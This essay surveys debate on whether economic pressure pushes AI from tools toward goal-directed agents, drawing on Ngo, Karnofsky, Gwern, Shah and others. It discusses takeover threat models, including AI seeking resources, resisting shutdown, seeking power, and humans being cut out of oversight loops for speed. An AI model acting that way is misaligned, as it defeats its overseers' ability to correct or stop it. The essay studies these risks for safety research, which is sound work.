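# Do economic pressures push AI toward agency? Richard Ngo's argument and the replies to it

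## What did Ngo argue, and on what conditions?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that supplies information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. Agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself. The distinction matters to people who study the dangers of advanced AI, because many of the worst scenarios involve a system acting on a plan of its own, and a system that only answers questions seems to have far fewer ways to do that. Hence a hope: perhaps developers could get most of the benefit of very capable AI by building tools and stopping there. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave a short reply to that hope. Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that economic pressure will favour the most agentic systems, because those will be the most useful. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs about as well as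 people across a wide range of tasks.)

The reply combines claims that need different evidence. One is that buyers reward autonomy, meaning how much, and for how long, a system acts without human approval. Autonomy in this sense doesn't show whether the system has goals, so the reply also depends on the claim that training a system for autonomy gives it goals of its own. Those goals may be small, like tidying a spreadsheet, so the danger Ngo has in mind also requires that they become large in scale.

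### The tool AI proposal

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the case for tools in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on "Friendly" AI. A reader reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores many routes on things like distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing about the program would lead it to trick anyone.

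Karnofsky then generalised the example into two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the result for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. An agent instead executes A. Programmers can choose between the two wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it. Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this, so an AGI running in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same AGI running as an agent.

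Karnofsky had already addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He did not really deny it, but replied that a programmer who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed and would be unlikely to apply anyone's theory of safe goals. He thought the remedy would be security measures against such people. This reply assumes that only a reckless few would build agents. Ngo's argument holds even if nobody is reckless, because it requires only that firms prefer the more useful product. Karnofsky's proposal also doesn't draw a sharp line between tools and agents, since he was willing to let a tool collect data with fewer human checks once experience had shown the process working as intended.

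### Agency as a matter of degree

Ngo's question about agency is part of what he calls the second species argument. *AGI safety from first principles* restates that argument at the end: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals; those goals will by default conflict with what people want; and humanity will lose control of its future. If developers built only tool AI, the claim about agents would be false and the argument would fail.

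Why should goals lead to a struggle for control? The usual answer appeals to instrumental subgoals, aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with a wide range of final goals. Ngo accepts this but notices how much it assumes. The reasoning applies only to a system whose final goals are big enough to benefit from such things, and which would pursue them even to extreme outcomes. He calls the cluster of abilities behind such behaviour goal-directed agency. He also thinks the standard formal account of goals is little help in spotting it, because one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function. So Ngo lists six abilities instead, each a spectrum:

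- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there. An AI that learned only from abstract, third-person data might model the world in great detail and leave itself out.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, long ones included. Developers might limit a system to certain kinds of plan, such as solving one subproblem and then the next.
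- Consequentialism: it decides among plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only partly, since they also follow rules about what one may do.
- Scale: its choices respond to effects that lie far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best. People with conflicting impulses fall short here.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, where an inflexible system would carry on with the old routine.

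A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is somewhat consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers based on congestion, and it may have a trace of the others. A question-answering system could do its job without planning or without consequentialism, though the question-and-answer format does not rule out either.

Ngo's satnav is nearly the same example as Karnofsky's Google Maps, but the two men classify it differently. Karnofsky calls the software a tool because, once it has calculated a route, it only displays the route and waits. Ngo looks at the calculation itself and finds a little agency there. These tests can give very different results. A script that emails an engineer whenever a server goes down acts without asking anybody, but has no goals worth mentioning. A system that only prints text could, in principle, plan a long way ahead and choose its words for their effect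 on the reader.

High agency is not sufficient for danger either. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

### The economic argument

The argument itself takes up only a few sentences of "Goals and Agency", the part of the work that contains the six traits. Laid out in steps, with one or two that Ngo leaves implicit, it runs like this:

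1. How agentic the most advanced AIs are will depend on their training regime, meaning the tasks, data and feedback by which developers train a model.
2. Nobody knows which regimes will work best for producing AGI, and several may prove viable.
3. Some of the viable regimes will produce more agentic systems than others.
4. More agentic systems will be more useful. The broader the task, the more it helps if an AI can work out how to reach its assigned goal in ways that its developers never specifically trained.
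5. Alignment problems, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers intended, will not become serious until AGI is close.
6. So economic pressure will push researchers towards the regimes that produce the most agentic AIs.

Ngo's argument has two conditions, an "if" about whether there are multiple regimes and an "assuming" about when alignment problems arise. Both are easy to overlook in his sentence but deserve attention.

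Market demand can influence how agentic AGI is only if more than one training regime leads to AGI. If the only route is predicting text, AGI might arrive with very little agency, whatever customers would like. If the only route is reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and those that earn more reward become more likely) inside a rich simulated world, AGI will probably be agentic even if every customer would have preferred a tool. In practice, the condition is easier to meet than it sounds because developers can combine methods. They can train a model on text first and then add as much reinforcement learning as seems profitable, so demand can affect how agentic the model becomes.

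Ngo's argument depends more on the assumption about alignment. An agent that deletes the wrong files or twists its instructions is worth less to the person paying for it, so a developer who runs into such failures early has a commercial reason to prefer less agentic systems. Karnofsky's safety advantage would then be reflected in the price. How early and how bad the failures would have to be is hard to say, since buyers tolerate many faults in a product that saves them enough work. The assumption is also worrying, because if it holds, the pressure towards agency will have had most of its effect by the time the problems become serious.

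Ngo illustrates what "more useful" means by comparing two question-answering systems. One is competent at the job its designers set, answering questions accurately, but has no goal of its own. The other has the goal of helping its users understand the world. Suppose a user asks each system what dose of a medicine will cure a cold, when the medicine does nothing for colds. The accurate system could state the standard dose and stop. The helpful one has reason to notice the mistake behind the question, find out what the user believes, decide what to explain first and try another way if the explanation fails. That takes planning, flexibility and some concern for how things turn out, and people would probably rather pay for a system that has them.

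Both systems are tools by Karnofsky's test, because they only print text and leave the user to act on it. So if Ngo is right, demand can make AI more agentic even where nobody has asked for autonomy, and a rule that AI may only answer questions would not remove that pressure.

But the example is weaker as evidence that useful systems must have goals. Buyers pay for how a system behaves, and a system might ask good follow-up questions because training rewarded that habit, without having the goal of helping the user understand. Ngo himself borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" and applies it to image classifiers and, probably, to game-playing systems such as AlphaStar. He writes only that the goal-directed version "might be much more useful". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has questioned whether this kind of usefulness requires goals at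 all.

### How modest the claim is

Ngo starts from a view more favorable to tool AI than his conclusion is. He does not think that intelligence alone produces agency, although he expects very intelligent systems to acquire its components more easily. He sees agency as a set of capabilities that develop only if training selects for them. The language models of 2020 could already answer a wide range of questions, and he could imagine their successors answering questions that no human can while still having none of the six traits. He compares such systems to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but is not very goal-directed in its own right.

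Ngo supports this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the cognitive skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. He suggests that developers might find it easier to build a machine that does scientific research than one that shares deeply ingrained human features like goals and desires. People may see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked only because evolution selected their ancestors for taking action.

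This is only suggestive. The familiar examples of the paradox involve seeing and moving, and extending it to wanting things is a further step. Planning, at least, came early to AI in narrow settings. Ngo himself describes how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, explores many branches of the game tree before it picks a move. The paradox also concerns how hard a trait is to build, which may not matter for long if customers will pay for the trait and developers set out to train it.

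Ngo also gives the case against his own view. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, and AI developers may have to recreate those conditions, using reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world or perhaps extended conversations. Agents that strategise over long periods will tend to do better in such training, so it will favour agency even if the developers only wanted intelligence. Competition among many agents might strengthen the effect, though Ngo is unsure, because interaction among many humans also produced altruism.

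Ngo does not recommend following the market, either. He thinks most safety researchers would prioritise research that leads to less agentic AGIs, then use those systems to help align more agentic ones later. The economic argument is a supporting consideration, and market pressure does not appear in the premise about agency when he restates the second species argument at the end of the work. He bases that premise on the many training environments that reinforce goal-directedness and on the tendency of goals to grow in scope.

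### From small goals to large ones

If developers do build systems with goals, they will train them on tasks much smaller and shorter than the ones people care about in the real world, so training won't directly select for large-scale goals. Ngo still thinks goals learned on small tasks will probably generalise to larger scales, as human goals have. Evolution never much favoured people who cared about events on the other side of the world or several centuries ahead, yet some people now devote their lives to such concerns.

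Ngo sketches a few ways that training could give AI agents large-scale goals, though he calls the attempt speculative. An agent might apply its attitudes towards things in a simulation to their counterparts in the much larger real world. An agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources might come to want as many as possible. Agents trained by competing in a small arena might keep trying to outcompete each other in the economy.

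Ngo also expects economic pressure to lead researchers to aim for this kind of generalisation deliberately, because some valuable jobs depend on it. His example is an AI chief executive, which would need to be able and motivated to choose between actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades. Developers can't train an AI on thousands of tasks that long, so they have to hope that what it learns from shorter ones carries over.

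In the comments below the piece, Ngo was less sure that goals expand by default. Ordering ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone thinks of doing it, and not only because of the cost. People understand "get a coffee" within an ordinary context and don't extend it to "ensure with maximum probability that I have coffee". Some people treat all their goals this way, and Ngo suggested that an AI could too. He thought the bounded version was more natural for tasks like managing a particular factory or solving a particular maths problem, but he was "pretty uncertain" about which would arise by default. The chief executive is a harder case, because the employer wants someone in that role to pursue broad goals.

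### Pressure on deployment

Economic pressure can also affect how AGIs are deployed. In "Control", a later part of the same work, Ngo considers running AGIs on secure hardware and allowing them only certain pre-approved actions, such as answering questions. This is close to Karnofsky's proposal, and Ngo grants that it seems significantly safer, but he thinks it is less likely in a competitive marketplace. Based on the trends of 2020, he thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI personal assistant on their phone. He argued that without technical solutions to the safety problems, people would have strong short-term economic incentives to ignore the lack of guarantees about "speculative future events".

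Ngo allows for some restraint. Governments, companies and nonprofits will differ in how they respond to safety concerns, and agreement will be easier if AI improves over decades and if weaker systems misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. The economic argument assumes that such early, visible misbehaviour won't happen. If it did, it would weaken the pressure towards agency and also help people coordinate against it.

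### Carlsmith's account and Ngo's later views

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses the incentives much more fully. He asks why anyone would build systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives and that also understand what they would gain from power over people. His main reason, like Ngo's, is usefulness, since designing experiments, selling products and winning wars all involve choosing actions by their likely results. (He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's more forceful version of the point in a footnote.) Carlsmith adds two reasons that would hold even if Ngo's first condition failed. Training planners may be the only efficient way to get systems that learn new tasks from little data, a suggestion he credits to Ngo, and planning may emerge unintentionally in any system that developers optimise hard enough. He also lists doubts,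 drawn heavily from unpublished work by Ben Garfinkel. Many tasks, like translation, seem to need no such planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the risks themselves may put developers off. He adds that predictions of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. His own version of the AI chief executive is a set of modules: one predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into sub-tasks. The whole system plans to maximise the company's earnings, even if no single module has that goal. People could fill some of these roles and provide a useful check, until pressure for efficiency pushed them out because they were too slow. Carlsmith writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that such planning systems were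 not uniquely useful.

Ngo's position moved somewhat after 2020, mostly through a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AGI threatens human survival. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a write-up from that debate, he still began by observing that AIs had solved several of the field's grand challenges, including chess, while being far less general than people had expected. But in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he described reasoning about intermediate steps towards a goal as core to general intelligence. He agreed that as this ability grows, it becomes increasingly unnatural for a system to make an exception for humans, or to keep its goals small while it abstracts freely about everything else. He also doubted that developers could make a highly competent system "myopic", or indifferent to the long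 term, because the training that made it competent must have pushed it towards achieving things over long periods. This fits poorly with his 2020 example of a brilliant question-answerer with no agency at all. His remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky concerned systems around or somewhat above human level, which he hoped would surpass people at useful work such as mathematics and alignment research before they surpassed them at seeking power. He observed that breeders have selected dogs for a long time, and no one worries that dogs want to take over the world. His view of the market had changed little. He expected systems that could work competently for minutes or hours, then for a day, then for months, with "a push towards increasingly autonomous, increasingly efficient systems", and he expected people who feared losing a race to cut corners. A year later, in a comment that the economics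 blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), he said a newer paper aimed to establish power-seeking by misaligned AGI as "a credible scientific hypothesis".

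## How does Gwern's case that tools become agents differ from Ngo's?

Gwern Branwen's case is older than Ngo's and claims more. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are worth more to their owners because they can act without waiting for a person. They will also be more intelligent, because a system learns and predicts better when it can choose what to compute and what to study. Gwern's index page, the *‘AI safety’ tag*, dates the essay to 2016, four years before Ngo's report, but Gwern has since added to it, including remarks on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

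### The person as the bottleneck

The economic half of Gwern's case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The overall speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − p), however large s gets, because the rest of the job takes as long as before.

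If a job takes nine minutes of machine work and one minute for a person to approve the result, dropping the approval would make it only about 1.1 times faster. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its work takes 0.09 minutes, and the approval takes up 92% of the remaining 1.09 minutes. Even an infinitely fast machine would then save only about five more seconds, while removing the approval would make the job about 12 times faster. The person takes as long as before, but the machine's improvement has greatly increased the speedup from removing the approval.

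Gwern's clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up the software could at most double the program's speed, a crippling handicap against rivals with no overseer. Gwern is therefore not very surprised by the disaster at Knight Capital, a firm whose trading software malfunctioned in 2012 and ran up enormous losses before the staff could stop it. No profitable high-frequency trading firm could keep many people in the loop, so few were in a position to step in. Staffing can also limit human oversight. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

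In human-computer chess teams, the person's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were often not grandmasters let the program do most of the work, but still won games by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, Gwern says, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, even slips of the mouse. People were left mainly with preparing openings. This change is unusually easy to see in chess, though, because every game has a clear result and the program is built to win, which is also its human partner's goal. A company that lets software negotiate its contracts might take years to find out whether having a manager check them had been worth the delay.

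The arithmetic also leaves out the benefit of approval, which is that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the person's minute costs a dollar, and once in ten thousand jobs the machine makes a $50,000 mistake that the person would catch. Each approval then saves five dollars on average, so the firm should keep it unless the delay costs more than four dollars. In some work, the check is part of the product. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders and policymakers. A laboratory that skipped validation would just have more untested ideas.

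Gwern answers that people get worse at checking a machine's work as they do less of the work themselves, like drivers who follow a satnav without looking at the road signs. Eventually they introduce more errors than they correct. This is plausible where the machine is already better than its supervisor at the whole task, including detecting its own failures, but it is not always true where the machine is only faster. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together might slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", which allows the same exception as Ngo's assumption about alignment problems.

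### Choosing what to learn

The other half of the essay has no real counterpart in Ngo's economic argument. Gwern counts as an action any choice a system makes about its own computing and learning, and finds such choices improving performance at every level:

- Within a single computation, a translation network can use "attention" to look back at the parts of a sentence that matter most for the word it is about to produce.
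- During training, a program can select the examples that a network still gets wrong, since the ones it already gets right have little left to teach it.
- In collecting data, an image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat can ask for more cats.
- In design, a search program can choose a network's layers and settings, which researchers would otherwise pick by trial and error.
- In an environment, a system can try things and see what happens. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, because it could explore positions that the records did not contain.

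The gains can be very large in principle. Suppose a system must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". To locate it within one thousandth using randomly chosen examples, the system needs about a thousand of them. If it can choose its examples, it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. In general, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Real data rarely divides so neatly, but the example shows why learning from a fixed dataset can take far more examples than learning from chosen ones.

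A fixed dataset sometimes contains almost no examples of what a tool needs to learn. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip anything, so a tool trained on a recording of its movements would learn very little about gripping. An agent can try its best guess, keep whatever came close to working and try again. Similarly, Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the records used them.

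This is good evidence that choosing well helps a system learn. It is weaker evidence against tools, because most of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A network with attention can still print an answer and wait, and so can one whose layers another program designed. Karnofsky's proposal permits all of this, since it only requires that people carry out the resulting action. A system conflicts with tool AI only when it has to act on the world to get its data, as the robot arm does, and even then its actions may be confined to a laboratory. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more the more layers it controls. That may be right, but a developer can still decide at which layer to stop, and the essay does not show how much performance is lost by stopping early. Gwern also concedes that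 more flexible systems are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

### The superset proof

Gwern offers a short proof that the best possible agent performs at least as well as the best possible tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just give its answer, and it will do better wherever acting helps. Gwern calls the proof trivial and adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration.

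The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible systems, and developers have to use the ones that training finds. Curve fitting has the same problem. Every straight line is also a cubic curve (with two coefficients set to zero), so the best cubic fits at least as well as the best line. Yet given five noisy measurements, a fitted line will often predict the sixth better than a fitted cubic, because the cubic has more ways to go wrong and five points are too few to rule them out. Similarly, an agent has more to learn than a tool, including when not to act.

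"At least as well" also allows for a tie, which would give a buyer no reason to pay extra for the agent. A buyer would compare the two systems after subtracting the costs of training, running and mistakes. An agent that scores 2% higher on the task but occasionally wipes a database may be a bad purchase. The proof also assumes that the agent will hold back whenever that is best, and people who worry about agents doubt exactly this.

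### Where Gwern and Ngo disagree

Both writers expect the market to favour agents, but they differ over what a developer would give up by refusing to build one. Ngo thinks the loss might be mostly commercial, since he can imagine a system with no agency that answers questions no human can. A cautious government could then keep a highly capable tool and accept the inconvenience. Gwern thinks the tool would also be less intelligent, so the government would lose scientific answers as well as convenience. His argument therefore depends less on Ngo's condition that several training regimes lead to AGI, since even a developer who cared only about accurate predictions would have a reason to choose an agent.

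Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agency". A classifier that requests more cat photos has agency in Gwern's sense, but almost none of the self-awareness, long-range planning or concern for distant effects on Ngo's list. *AGI safety from first principles* allows that systems trained by reinforcement learning may fail to develop all the aspects of goal-directedness if their training consists mainly of answering questions. Ngo comes close to Gwern at one point, when he notes that an agent able to modify itself has an incentive to become more agentic, since that would help it achieve its goals. But that agent already has goals, whereas Gwern's argument is meant to apply to a system that only has to predict well.

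Karnofsky, Ngo and Gwern define agency differently, so they classify Google Maps differently. Karnofsky called it a tool, and Ngo saw a trace of agency in its rerouting. Gwern suggests that it might be a "secret agent" because its advice changes the traffic, it receives data about the changed traffic, and Google presumably keeps testing variations on users to see which ones increase use. This is a fair description of Google and its software together, but it is less convincing for the route-finder alone, since the company does the testing and decides which version to keep.

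A system could run experiments to improve its predictions and still score low on Ngo's traits. A program that picks the next compound for a chemist to test, for example, needn't plan far ahead or respond to distant effects. A system whose experiments had no natural limit would be more worrying. Gwern repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world they are about. How worrying a system is therefore depends largely on how large its aims become, which its need for data doesn't determine.

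Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that intelligence and agency will stay separate for long in practice. He accepts that they are different, and that training a network to predict text mostly produces intelligence. But he thinks unlimited training of this kind would eventually produce agency too, especially if the text included records of what earlier versions of the system had done. He also thinks that well before then, training produces something people can easily turn into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do so. The claim about unlimited training is hard to test, but the second claim requires only a developer with a good predictor and an incentive to turn it into an agent. That second claim supports Ngo's economic argument even if Ngo is right that a predictor can be highly intelligent without being agentic.

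A very capable question-answering AI might also recommend creating an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal. The AI is its owner's most capable resource, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. In the discussion below the piece, the author defended this as true of a toy case and said the real question was how far it generalised. A person would still have to accept the plan, and could ask for a different one.

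### Barak's reply: tools and agents will specialise

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, responds differently to Gwern. He argues that tools and agents will specialise, though he doesn't deny that agents are useful or claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. In his view, intelligence grows with the computation that goes into a model, and the most efficient way to use a lot of computation is to train on data that already exists. A model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. So he pictures an "intelligence forklift", a huge predictive model that took 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter on top that turns it into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent.

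The success of language models supports Barak against the half of Gwern's essay about intelligence. Gwern wrote that a tool trained on a static dataset "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", yet models trained mainly on existing text became the most general AI systems anyone had built. But Gwern's view of reinforcement learning is fairly close to Barak's. He calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommends it for learning to control things, which is compatible with a predictive model doing the early learning.

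Barak's figure has held up less well. It described systems of the GPT-3.5 generation, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, using it to teach models to reason through long problems and operate software. By 2026 the adapter is no longer so light. The share of computation a training stage uses also doesn't measure how much it contributes to ability. AlphaGo's self-play would have mattered just as much if it had taken little computation, because it raised the program from professional to superhuman play.

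An AI built as a tool may still have some agency. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a non-profit that works on non-agentic AI, argues that a model trained to imitate human text also picks up some of the goal-directedness of the people who wrote it. Gwern similarly says that GPT-3's skill at playing the part of an agent made the dangers of planning inside a tool seem less theoretical. Playing an agent is weaker than having a goal, but it leaves a developer who wants an agent with less to teach the model.

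Barak's picture is therefore a problem for anyone who hopes the market will stop at tools. If most of the expense goes into a predictive model that the developer wants anyway, turning it into an agent adds only the cost of the adapter. The cheaper the adapter, the less customers need to offer for autonomy before a developer supplies it.

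## Does demand for useful AI produce AI with goals of its own?

A predictive model with an adapter on top can run code and book flights for hours without having any goals of its own. Whether commercial pressure also gives it goals is a separate question, which Rohin Shah, who now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, has written about at length. His 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* disputes an argument that tries to derive goals from mathematics alone, though it is easy to misread as a reply to arguments like Ngo's. Shah wrote a year later that people sometimes cited economic pressure as an objection to the post, but that such pressure was compatible with what he had said.

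### What the mathematics proves

According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids certain losing choices must act as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, a trader can return the person's original fruit and keep three pennies. A superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't accept such a series of trades. On this argument, it will therefore maximise expected utility, which will lead it to gather resources and resist shutdown.

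Shah replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A policy is a complete rule for what a system does after every possible history h. For any policy, we can define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, and every other policy scores less. (If systems can switch themselves off, any deviation must also forfeit all later utility. Otherwise, a policy that switches itself off after three steps would score 3, and another policy could beat it by deviating once to stay on and scoring more later.) A robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximises a function that rewards those twitches. It has no use for money or power, and no trader can exploit it.

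The theorem has more content if the system's preferences depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on the history that led to it. But the mathematics doesn't require an AI to have such preferences. Shah also accepts that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about people, so an argument that relies on it is no longer purely mathematical.

If it were mathematically necessary for every superintelligent system to have goals, developers could only try to make those goals good. But if systems have goals because people choose to build them that way, developers can look for other designs that do the same work and try to persuade their colleagues to use them.

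### The person and the AI together

In a January 2019 follow-up, Shah considered the economic argument that because people build AI to help achieve their goals, it seems natural that they would build AI that has goals too. Shah noticed that this shows only that the person and the AI, taken together, should pursue a goal. If the AI is much more intelligent than the person, it probably makes sense to let it make nearly all the decisions, and it might then look goal-directed anyway. Even so, the few decisions left to the person could matter. For example, a person might decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI might plan only as far as that evening. Together they could finish a project that takes years, although the AI never had an aim that lasted more than a day. Shah did not call this safe, since very powerful planning over a single day could do a lot of damage.

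He also suggested that a corrigible agent, one that tries to do what people want and lets them correct it, might be extremely capable without having long-term goals of its own. He added that an agent trained to imitate people would count as agent AI because it would act in the world, but it might be only as goal-directed as the people it copied.

Shah has a harder time answering the argument that goals help systems find solutions nobody has thought of. His example is move 37, an unexpected winning move that AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shah called this a good argument and admitted that people knew few other ways to exceed human performance. He suggested training a system to reason like a person and then letting it think for much longer than a person could, or building one that asks what its user wants whenever the options are very different. Either might work, but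 a customer who wants a new drug has no obvious reason to prefer them to a system with goals.

Shah also doubted that reinforcement learning, as it stood in 2019, would produce AI with long-term goals. In theory, a reinforcement learner maximises its long-term reward, but he thought the agents of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before. They also trained in separate episodes, so one could expect them to pursue goals only until the episode ended. Training an AI chief executive this way would require many complete careers' worth of experience. Shah inferred that developers would need some other method, which might not produce goals. Ngo instead expected goals learned in short tasks to carry over to longer ones. Shah later moved somewhat towards Ngo's view. He now thought deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to AGI than he had supposed, and this made him expect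 powerful systems to be more goal-directed.

Even in 2019, Shah thought goal-directed AI was the likely default, because the things people want from AI are easy to phrase as goals and reinforcement learning is meant to produce systems that pursue them. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) concluded that researchers should look for designs that keep the economic benefits without the goals. Shah and Ngo therefore agree that economic pressure favors goal-directed AI, and disagree mainly about how much room it leaves for other designs.

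### Can the alternatives compete?

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, doubted that an AI could avoid having goals by imitating people. He argued that because people are partly goal-directed, an imitator seemingly has to reason in the same sort of way to predict what they would do in a new situation. An imitator that can't cope with new situations is more like a tool. Rohin Shah replied that an assistant which pursued X while he did, and switched to Y when he did, was really directed at "whatever goal Rohin has". Because it would often be unsure what he wanted, it would have less reason than a human to protect itself or gather resources.

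Another commenter, ESRogs, pointed out that this reply depends on the network continuing to learn. If a developer trains a network to imitate someone pursuing X and then stops the training, the network will probably keep pursuing X after the person has moved on. Shah agreed and explained that he had in mind a system that keeps learning from the person it serves, which is a much narrower proposal than imitation in general. A network that has stopped learning can still obey a new instruction, but only if its training made it obedient, and copying human behaviour doesn't guarantee that.

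Dai's other objection was that competition may push designers of alternatives to goal-directed agents towards something very like them. Goal-directed agents give developers efficiency "for free", while any alternative has to be both safe and efficient. Shah answered that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient once that risk is counted. He hoped to convince the relevant people of the risk, but recognised that they might underestimate it or be caught in a race. His answer works only if developers expect the loss and would bear a good part of it. They are less likely to expect it if, as Ngo assumes, alignment problems stay mild until AGI is close, because they would have few early failures to learn from.

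Dai also suggested a reason people might want an AI to have goals. A group of people who don't trust one another could build an agent whose goals combine theirs, check that it had those goals, and let it act for all of them. Most arguments about demand concern behaviour, which a system might produce without any goal, but this group would want the goals themselves. The group would need a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals, because without one the agent would offer little more assurance than a contract.

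Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made a different criticism of arrangements in which the AI plans and a person acts. If the person follows a plan blindly because they can't understand it, they have become an extension of the AI, and if they can understand it, they may as well read it and let the AI carry it out. The criticism of blind obedience seems right, and it applies to Karnofsky's tool, whose safety depends on a person being able to judge what it recommends. The second criticism is less convincing, because a person carrying out a plan can stop halfway if a supplier turns out not to exist or a patient reacts badly, and they lose that chance if they only approve the plan in advance.

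Shah had offered Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without seeking power. Kosoy replied that Google Maps plans only within a model of the roads that its makers supplied, whereas a general intelligence has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model will include the fact that resources are useful. But a system can have such a model without wanting resources. The model would still affect its plans, so even a tool that wants nothing could recommend a plan that gave its user, or the tool itself, far too much power.

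### AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, takes the division of labour further in a model called comprehensive AI services. Many systems each do a limited job, and together they solve problems that none could solve alone. Shah described one version in which a planner has an hour to produce a good plan, and a separate system has an hour to carry out the next step and leave instructions for whatever follows. Each service may have a goal, but only for the hour it runs.

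The arrangement is commercially plausible, since companies already divide work among people who don't know the whole strategy. But the combined system could still have long-term goals, as in Carlsmith's example of a modular chief executive. Ngo's version raises a different difficulty. Services suit jobs for which developers can supply plenty of training, but a broad system that transfers what it learned elsewhere might run a company better than a collection of specialists. How much better would depend on how well the job divides into parts, which probably varies a lot between, say, running a warehouse and negotiating a merger.

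### From weak goals to strong ones

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence still pushes a system towards goal-directed behaviour once it has some goals. She distinguished systems that weakly have goals, with some drive towards something at least sometimes, from systems that strongly have them and pursue outcomes consistently. A system with several conflicting urges wastes effort, so it has a reason to make itself more consistent. If this is right, the market could produce a system with only a few weak preferences, and the pressure to be coherent could then turn it into a determined maximiser.

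Shah accepted this step but criticised the earlier one, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Grace thought the force probably disappears when a system has no goals, and didn't know how strong it is otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concluded that there is "non-zero pressure" towards coherence if a system is already at least minimally goal-directed, and Shah approved the summary. That pressure could be very small, and a system also needs some way to respond to it, such as the ability to change itself or a training process that penalises wasted effort.

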